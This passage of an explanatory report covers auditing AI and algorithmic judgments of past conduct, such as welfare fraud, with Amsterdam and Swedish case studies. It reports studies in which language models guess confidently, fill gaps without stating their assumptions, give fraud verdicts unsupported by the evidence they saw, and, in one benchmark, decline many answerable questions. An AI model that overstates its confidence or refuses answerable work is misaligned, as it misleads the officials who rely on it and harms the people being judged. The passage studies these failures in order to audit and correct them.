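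On average, the set is guaranteed to contain the true verdict in at least 90% of new cases. Unlike Chow's rule, this method works even if the model's probabilities are poor, though a poor model tends to produce larger sets. The guarantee requires that the new cases resemble the old ones and that the old verdicts were correct.

None of these methods guarantees anything about a particular person. A conformal system could meet its 90% target by being right about everyone with a simple record and wrong about the 10% of people with complicated ones. If only five people in 1,000 are guilty, it could return "innocent" for everybody and be right 99.5% of the time while missing every guilty person.

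Developers can prevent that last result by setting separate cutoffs for guilty and innocent people, so that the 90% guarantee applies to each group. Even then, the system could return only "fraud" for about 99 of the 995 innocent people and at most five guilty ones, so a woman with that result would probably be innocent. The guarantee also covers only the population that the developers sampled, and she belongs to many, such as cleaners, recent claimants and people with two jobs.

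### How often language models guess

A language model may write a fluent verdict on a file even without enough information. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures a related tendency with factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The models get no documents or search tools and are told that declining is better than answering wrongly. To measure how often a model guesses instead of declining, the company calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

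Artificial Analysis gives these rates for October and November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | How often it guesses when it doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

A model that answers more questions correctly isn't always better at withholding wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it got about 12% wrong, or roughly 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon got only 48% right, but about 2% wrong.

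Which of the two is better depends on the penalty for a mistake. The company deducts one point, which makes it worth answering at anything above 50% confidence. With a penalty of ten points, Fable's score would fall to about −41 and Argon's to about 28. (Fable might decline more often if the instructions mentioned such a penalty.)

Developers can reduce guessing quickly. On an earlier version of the test, the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But these questions test memory, and a model that guesses about obscure facts may be more careful when it is given a file to read. The incomplete unemployment cases that Afane and colleagues used are a closer test of judgment from records, and AI platforms usually gave a verdict on those too.

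Models also tend to fill gaps in a question without saying so. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) included questions that left out whom or what they were about. When models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or noted the missing context. A model that did this with a court record could easily mistake one person for another with the same name.

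The wording of a question can make false answers more likely. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six models gave false answers 33.4% of the time when asked what a made-up concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. If an official asks a model why a claimant hid her wages, the model may likewise supply a motive for something she never did. It is safer to ask first whether the file shows that she hid them.

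### Whether a verdict rests on the evidence

A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *FraudSMSWalker*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with text messages, such as notices about a delayed parcel, and the web pages they linked to. Nine AI agents examined 699 cases, 332 of them fraudulent. The researchers hid the web addresses so the agents couldn't rely on a site's reputation. Many legitimate pages had login or payment forms, which scammers also use.

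The agents recognised 64% to 90% of the frauds but only 13% to 30% of the legitimate cases. The most accurate, Qwen3.6-Plus, was right 51% of the time, less than the 52.5% it would have scored by calling every case legitimate. It called 84% of the frauds fraudulent, but also 79% of the legitimate cases. Its accusations therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which made them almost worthless as evidence. GPT-5.5 accused legitimate senders slightly more often than fraudulent ones.

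Another language model then checked whether what each agent had seen supported its conclusion. This checker wasn't given the right answers, and it agreed with human reviewers in 91% of a sample. It found enough support for 32% of the verdicts from the best agent and about 10% of those from the worst. Qwen3.6-Plus gave 356 correct verdicts, but only 56 had enough support. Agents often inferred fraud from an ordinary login form or a page that wouldn't load.

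The agents had to answer yes or no, so an agent that had seen too little evidence had to guess. Some web pages had also changed or disappeared. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-Plus saved copies of the pages, its bias reversed, and it recognised 83% of the legitimate cases but only 30% of the frauds. When they also revealed the web addresses, it recognised 26% of the legitimate cases and 76% of the frauds. So the study doesn't show that AI agents always accuse too readily. Newer models may do better, and judging a web page differs from judging a person. But a system whose verdicts depend this much on how the evidence is presented shouldn't decide whether someone committed fraud.

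### A format for uncertain verdicts

Developers can require a model to fill in a form that shows gaps in the record. For the woman whose employer reported $3,000 in wages, the form might begin with the verdict "The record does not establish fraud" and a next step, such as asking her for payslips. The rest could look like this, with the probabilities from the earlier example.

| Account | Probability | Evidence for it | Missing evidence | What would change the probability |
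|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 50% | The file shows no earnings, and many claimants misread the form | Her explanation and the instructions she received | Wrong advice from an official would raise it, and a clear earlier warning would lower it |
| Agency error | 25% | The file shows no earnings, and the agency sometimes loses declarations | The log of what she submitted | A log entry with the wages would nearly prove it |
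| Deliberate fraud | 20% | She gained from the missing wages | Any sign that she knew they counted | A forged payslip would raise it |
| Another person's act | 5% | The employer identified the worker only by social security number | The employer's identity check | A different worker's photograph would nearly prove it |

Listing several explanations makes it harder to leave out an innocent one. The model should also state why it thinks the record belongs to this woman, and cite the page of the file for each piece of evidence so that a person or another program can check it. Once the agency learns what happened, it can calculate the Brier score of each probability.

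A developer can also test the last column by adding the log entry to a copy of the file and running the model again. If the probability of fraud stays at 20%, the form didn't describe how the model reaches its verdict.

A model may also fill in the form with the same phrases for everyone, and busy officials may then read only the verdict. It would help to leave out remote possibilities, to keep a row for "none of these", and to measure whether officials who see the form make fewer mistakes than those who see only a score.

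### Whether written caution means anything

Words such as "possibly" may reflect a model's writing style rather than its uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge multiplied the odds of an error by only about 2.2. The amount of hedging scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An official who checked only the hedged verdicts would miss most of the mistakes.

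The study compared models' wording with whether they were right, not with their internal confidence. A model could assign a high probability to a wrong answer and therefore state it firmly. To find out whether the wording matches the model's own probabilities, researchers could ask it the same question many times. If it says "certainly" but gives a different verdict in four of ten attempts, "certainly" overstates its confidence.

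For a decision about a person, it matters more whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. Developers give it the same cases at several confidence targets, such as 50%, 75% and 90%. As the target rises, the model should decline more cases, and at least 90% of the verdicts it still gives at the highest target should be right. If it answers the same cases at every target, its caution affects only its wording. A probability tested this way is much more useful than a hedge, though only for cases like those in the test.

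### What happens to undecided cases

When a system declines to judge a case, staff or a default rule must still settle it. If a system reads 50,000 files and decides 40% of them, staff must review the other 30,000. At 15 minutes each, that is 7,500 hours, or about 200 weeks of full-time work for one person. A backlog delays payments to innocent people, and staff who try to clear it quickly may approve whichever outcome the system rated most likely. If the agency instead clears everyone in the undecided cases automatically, and a tenth of them are guilty, it clears 3,000 guilty people.

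The cost of declining should include these effects. In the earlier example, a review cost $60 and the agency reviewed everyone between 15% and 90%. If a backlog raises the cost to $150, the range narrows to between 37.5% and 75%. At $240, the two limits meet at 60% and declining is no longer worthwhile. An agency that can't afford reviews can also choose a milder step, such as a letter, which has a much lower threshold.

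Some models decline far more questions than they need to. In *Know2Guess* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. *PhantomBench* likewise found that models that often declined to explain made-up concepts also tended to decline real ones. But this trade-off varies between models. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, another small model in *Know2Guess*, declined 94% of the questions it should have declined and under 4% of those it should have answered.

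A useful refusal also leaves people with less work. *KGHaluBench* (2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions, recommends "constructive abstention", where the model tells people how to find reliable information. In a benefits case, the model could name the payslip or log entry that would settle the matter, so that a clerk can request it without reading the whole file.

Officials also need to know what they may do when a system returns "undecided". If they treat it as a mild accusation, it will harm people much as TransUnion's "potential match" did. If it always ends the case, a guilty claimant has a reason to withhold the payslip that would expose her. The agency could give her a reasonable time to send it or explain why she can't, then stop future payments if she does neither. That would limit the agency's loss, although she might keep money she had already received.

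## Auditing judgments about past conduct

A system that does well on test files can still do badly when an agency uses it on real people. An audit measures how often the system's judgments are wrong and identifies who suffers from the mistakes. Agencies can't learn this from the figures they already collect.

### Why ordinary performance figures mislead

Suppose a system examines 100,000 claims and flags 2,000. Staff investigate all 2,000 and find 800 guilty people, so the agency announces that 40% of its flags are right. Nobody has investigated the other 98,000 claimants. If 0.1% of them are guilty, the system missed 98 people and caught 89% of the guilty. If 2% are guilty, it missed 1,960 and caught only 29%. The agency would announce 40% in either case, so that figure doesn't show what share of the guilty the system caught.

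HMRC's Child Benefit pilot started from a random sample of claimants but investigated only those whom the travel data flagged, so the National Audit Office's figures can't show how many emigrants the data missed.

Appeals don't reveal all of a system's errors, because guilty people don't complain that it missed them, and innocent people may not know what to complain about. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national auditor, Riksrevisionen, examined how seven agencies guard against ethnic discrimination in their decisions. It warns that such discrimination can be hard to notice and report. No complaint about ethnic discrimination had led to consequences for any of the seven agencies. Discrimination may have been rare, but Sweden's equality ombudsman often lacked the evidence to pursue complaints, and many official decisions fall outside the discrimination ban it enforces.

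### Investigating a random sample

To find both kinds of error, an auditor has to investigate some people whom the system did not flag. The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as an error, and what evidence will settle it, before choosing any cases.
2. Draw people at random from both the flagged and the unflagged, and record each person's chance of selection.
3. Remove the scores and flags, shuffle the files together, and have investigators treat them all the same way.
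4. Weight each result by the inverse of the person's chance of selection, so that someone with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 people.

The third step is to keep the audit *blind*, because investigators who know that the system flagged someone may search harder. If they found 90% of the guilty people among the flagged but only half of those among the unflagged, the system would seem to miss far fewer guilty people than it does.

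The fourth step is called *inverse-probability weighting*. If π is a person's chance of selection, then:

estimated number of guilty people = the sum of 1/π over everyone the audit finds guilty

In the example, suppose the auditor investigates one in five of the flagged claimants and one in 100 of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Investigated | 400 | 980 |
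| Weight of each case | 5 | 100 |
| Found guilty | 160 | 7 |
| Estimated guilty | 800 | 700 |
| Estimated innocent | 1,200 | 97,300 |

Without the weights, the system seems to have caught 160 of 167 guilty people (96%), but with them it caught about 800 of 1,500 (53%). The false discovery rate is 60%, and the false positive rate is about 1.2%.

The estimate of 700 missed people is rough because it is based on only seven cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 280 to 1,440, so the system may have caught anywhere from 36% to 74% of the guilty. A larger sample of unflagged people would narrow the range.

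Unsettled cases can matter even more. If investigators couldn't reach a conclusion about 50 of the 980 unflagged people, those 50 would represent 5,000 claimants. The auditor should report them separately, because counting them as innocent could hide thousands of misses. The method also can't cover people who have no chance of being selected.

### When an audit finds no errors

Finding no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is:

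*r* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of the 980 unflagged claimants had been guilty, the rate among all 98,000 could still be about 0.3%, or 300 missed people.

Similarly, if an agency checks 100 random penalties and finds that none fell on an innocent person, it can rule out an error rate above about 3%, but the rate could still be 2%. If it imposes 10,000 penalties a year, as many as 300 innocent people could be paying them. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need to check about 3,000 random cases without finding an error. It can't estimate the rate from files it chose as good examples.

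### The burden on innocent people

Random checks subject people to investigation when nothing suggests they did anything wrong. In the example, 973 of the 980 unflagged people the auditor investigates are innocent. Their inconvenience matters, but the system already leads the agency to investigate about 1,200 innocent people, and without the audit nobody would know that the system misses nearly half of the guilty.

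The auditor can also make the checks much lighter than a fraud investigation. Staff can start with records the agency already holds, ask for a single document if those don't settle the matter, and keep paying the benefit in the meantime. The agency could pay people for their time and promise not to check the same person again for several years. Platforms can audit many decisions by reviewing posts again, without contacting anyone.

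Searching the homes of people picked at random would be much harder to justify. If a search is the only way to settle whether someone broke a rule, the agency should accept a less certain audit and report that it is less certain.

### Calibration and altered files

A random sample can also show whether a system is overconfident. Suppose it gives 1,000 people a 90% probability of fraud, and 900 of them are guilty. The system is calibrated for the 1,000 as a whole, but it can still be overconfident about a group within them. If 800 have steady wages and 760 of those are guilty, then only 140 of the 200 people with irregular wages are guilty. The other 30% of that group are innocent, three times the 10% that the score implies.

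Auditors should check the highest scores most thoroughly, because those may lead to the harshest sanctions. Small samples make this difficult. If a system gives 60 people a 99% probability of guilt and all 60 prove guilty, up to 5% of people with that score could still be innocent, based on the rule of three at 95% confidence.

Other tests use copies of files that the auditor has altered.

| Change to the file | What the system should do |
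|---|---|
| Remove the decisive item | Become less confident |
| Leave only evidence that fits two accounts equally well | Abstain |
| Add an item that points to innocence | Lower the probability of guilt |
| Change nothing, and run the file again | Give the same answer |

In the earlier benefits example, proof that the woman had undeclared wages made fraud 29% likely. Suppose her file also contains a forged payslip, which raises the probability to 90%. If the auditor removes the payslip, the probability should return to about 29%. If it stays at 90%, the system's verdict didn't depend on the evidence that justified it. The auditor must also delete any other mention of the payslip, such as a caseworker's note, because the system could still use it as evidence of the forgery.

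The bank entries of Mr M and Mr T would suit the second test. The test also needs some clear files, or a system that always abstained would get full marks.

For the third test, the auditor can estimate how far the verdict should move. A document that is 20 times as likely to exist if the person is innocent as if they are guilty should cut an 80% probability of guilt to about 17%. A system that moves only to 75% gives the document far too little weight. For comparison, the auditor can add something irrelevant, such as a library receipt, which shouldn't move the verdict at all.

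An auditor can run the same file through the system 20 times to see whether the verdict depends on chance. If the system accuses the person 14 times and clears them six times, none of those verdicts deserves much confidence. The auditor can also run the file through several equally good models to see whether they reach conflicting verdicts, a problem called predictive multiplicity.

These tests are cheap and burden nobody, so an auditor can run thousands of them. They show how a system responds to evidence, but the auditor has to investigate real cases to learn how often the system is wrong.

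### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried unusually hard to build a fair model for detecting incorrect welfare applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city spent roughly €500,000 on the model, called Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems more often. An advisory council that included welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some inputs, but still wanted the experiment stopped.

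The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later analysed the results by nationality. In the table, "wrongly flagged" means that staff thought the application didn't need an investigation.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
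| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that flags against them were more reliable. Both can be true because staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data to be worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ in this rate, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all the rates in the table at once. If the staff's judgments were biased against non-Dutch applicants, the last row would overstate how reliable the model's flags against them were.

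The city chose to equalise the second row to spread wrongful investigations evenly. During training, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation, and more weight to Western ones. This removed most of the gap between nationalities, but it widened the gap in false discovery rates and a gap between parents and people without children.

In 2023 the city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at choosing whom to investigate. The bias also seemed to reverse, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The city ended the pilot that November.

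Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about a tenth of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would appear nearly one time in five even if the model treated the sexes equally. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which could have helped show whether the bias was real, but any real bias would have harmed applicants in the meantime.

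The excess of flags is easier to explain. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If the two groups differed in no other way, a person with that score would have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess.

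More fundamentally, the city's tests measured only agreement with staff, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public Algorithm Register, ordinary benefits staff handled the applications that the model didn't flag and could still refer them for investigation. If they noticed nothing, nobody investigated. A blind investigation of, say, 200 random unflagged applications would have given a much better estimate of what the model missed.

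### Sweden's secret model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate for wrongly claiming a benefit for days off work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes how the agency refused requests for information about such systems for three years. It even refused to provide figures that it had already published in its annual reports. The reporters eventually obtained data from a separate supervisory body, which had used them in a critical report in 2018.

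The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and recorded whether the agency found a mistake in each person's claim. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* used the random group to estimate how common mistakes were among all 977,730 applicants. It then subtracted the mistakes found among the people the model selected to estimate how many the model missed.

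For example, if a fifth of applicants made mistakes, that would be about 196,000 people. The model could have found at most 5,082 of them, so it would have missed more than 97%. This doesn't show that it ranked people badly, since the agency investigated only about 0.5% of applicants based on its output. The comparison between groups is more useful.

| Group | How much likelier the model was to select them | How much likelier it was to flag those who had made no mistake |
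|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| People with a foreign background, compared with others | 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| People without a degree, compared with graduates | 3.3 times | 3 times |
| People earning below the median, compared with those above it | 3 times | 3 times |

In the random sample, women didn't make more mistakes than men. The sample included about 590 women and 460 men, so it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but a difference that small wouldn't explain why the model selected women so much more often. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) reported an earlier randomised experiment in which excess claims made up 28% of men's use of the benefit and 19% of women's.

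The results for people with a foreign background are less one-sided. Flags against them were 1.2 times as likely to be right as flags against other people. Even so, those who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation.

The agency later designed its own fairness test, which the 2017 model would largely have passed. A model fails the test only if a group's share of the people selected doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so a model could pass even if their share fell to just over 22%, which would mean selecting about 3.5 times as many women as men.

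The random sample also couldn't show who had cheated, because the caseworkers hadn't investigated intent. The agency likewise infers intent from the number of wrongly paid days when it estimates fraud, and choosing applications at random doesn't justify that inference. In a random sample, it found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications, and it labelled every application with two or more such days as fraud. That rule made nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes count as fraudulent, whereas a cutoff of four days would have made the share about 6%.

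Sweden's data protection regulator, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the reporters' article. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

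The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now receives data on absences from employers (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*). A record showing that a parent was at work on a day they claimed for is much better evidence than a resemblance to other people who made mistakes. However, the agency (Försäkringskassan in Swedish) hasn't given up on profiling. In a 2026 document, it says that it is developing and evaluating "risk-based selection profiles".

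### Who should audit

The two audits had nearly opposite kinds of access.

| | Amsterdam | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Code, documents and several versions | None |
| Access to outcomes | Totals from tests that the city ran for the reporters | Results for 6,129 people, without names |
| Evidence about unflagged people | Staff's judgments | A random sample |
| Main gaps | The reporters couldn't check individual records, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own results | The data were from 2017 and couldn't show combinations of traits, such as women with a foreign background |

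A full audit requires the model, the outcomes and a random sample of unflagged people. Journalists rarely get all three. They were able to expose the Swedish model only because another public body had kept the data and was willing to release them.

Public auditors are better placed to do this work regularly, because they can often demand records and don't run the systems they examine. But their audits need to include actual cases. Riksrevisionen found that the seven Swedish agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency, did too little to look for discrimination, but it didn't examine individual decisions. It also found that agencies were unsure which methods data protection law allowed, so clear rules for audit samples would help.

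Regulators can investigate a particular system, but an agency may end the inquiry by withdrawing the model, as happened in the Swedish case. The people that model had wrongly flagged got no ruling. Regulators could avoid this by completing inquiries into past use when a system may have harmed many people.

Court cases can uncover hidden evidence, but slowly. In October 2024 a group of organisations including Amnesty International asked France's highest administrative court to stop the use of a model that scores people who receive family and housing benefits. The claimants have since obtained an internal study from 2025 that acknowledged the model's discriminatory effects. In January 2026 the French benefits agency published the model's source code, which shows how it calculates a score but not how many of the people it flags are innocent. The group welcomed the publication but considered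 it insufficient.

It would make sense for agencies to run small random checks all year, and for a public auditor to choose the cases and hold the scores until the investigators finish. That would make it hard for an agency to leave out awkward files.

### What to publish, and when to stop a system

Agencies should publish how many people a system flagged, how the auditor chose the sample, and the rates of false positives and false negatives, with margins of uncertainty. They should break the figures down by group and list unsettled cases separately. The Swedish agency argued that disclosure would help fraudsters, but declined to explain how error rates for women or migrants would let anyone evade a check.

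An agency should also decide before an audit which results would make it stop, since it may be tempted to explain away bad ones afterwards. It can base this limit on how much harm each kind of error does. In the earlier table, a financial penalty required a 91% probability of guilt. If more than 9% of the people penalised are innocent, the agency must be penalising some people whose probability of guilt is below that threshold.

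Suppose an auditor investigates 300 randomly chosen penalties and finds that 42 of the people, or 14%, were innocent. The confidence interval runs from about 10% to 18%, so the agency should stop the penalties. If the auditor instead investigates 50 penalties and finds five innocent people, the interval runs from about 3% to 22%. The agency could then send letters instead of imposing penalties until a larger sample narrows the range enough to decide.

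Some failures should stop a system from issuing sanctions even if no one has estimated its error rate. Examples are a verdict that stays the same when the decisive evidence is removed, and an agency's inability to produce the records an auditor needs.

The agency will still have to judge people by some other method, which may be no better. Amsterdam had tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. After ending the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers. It promised a report on their biases but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.
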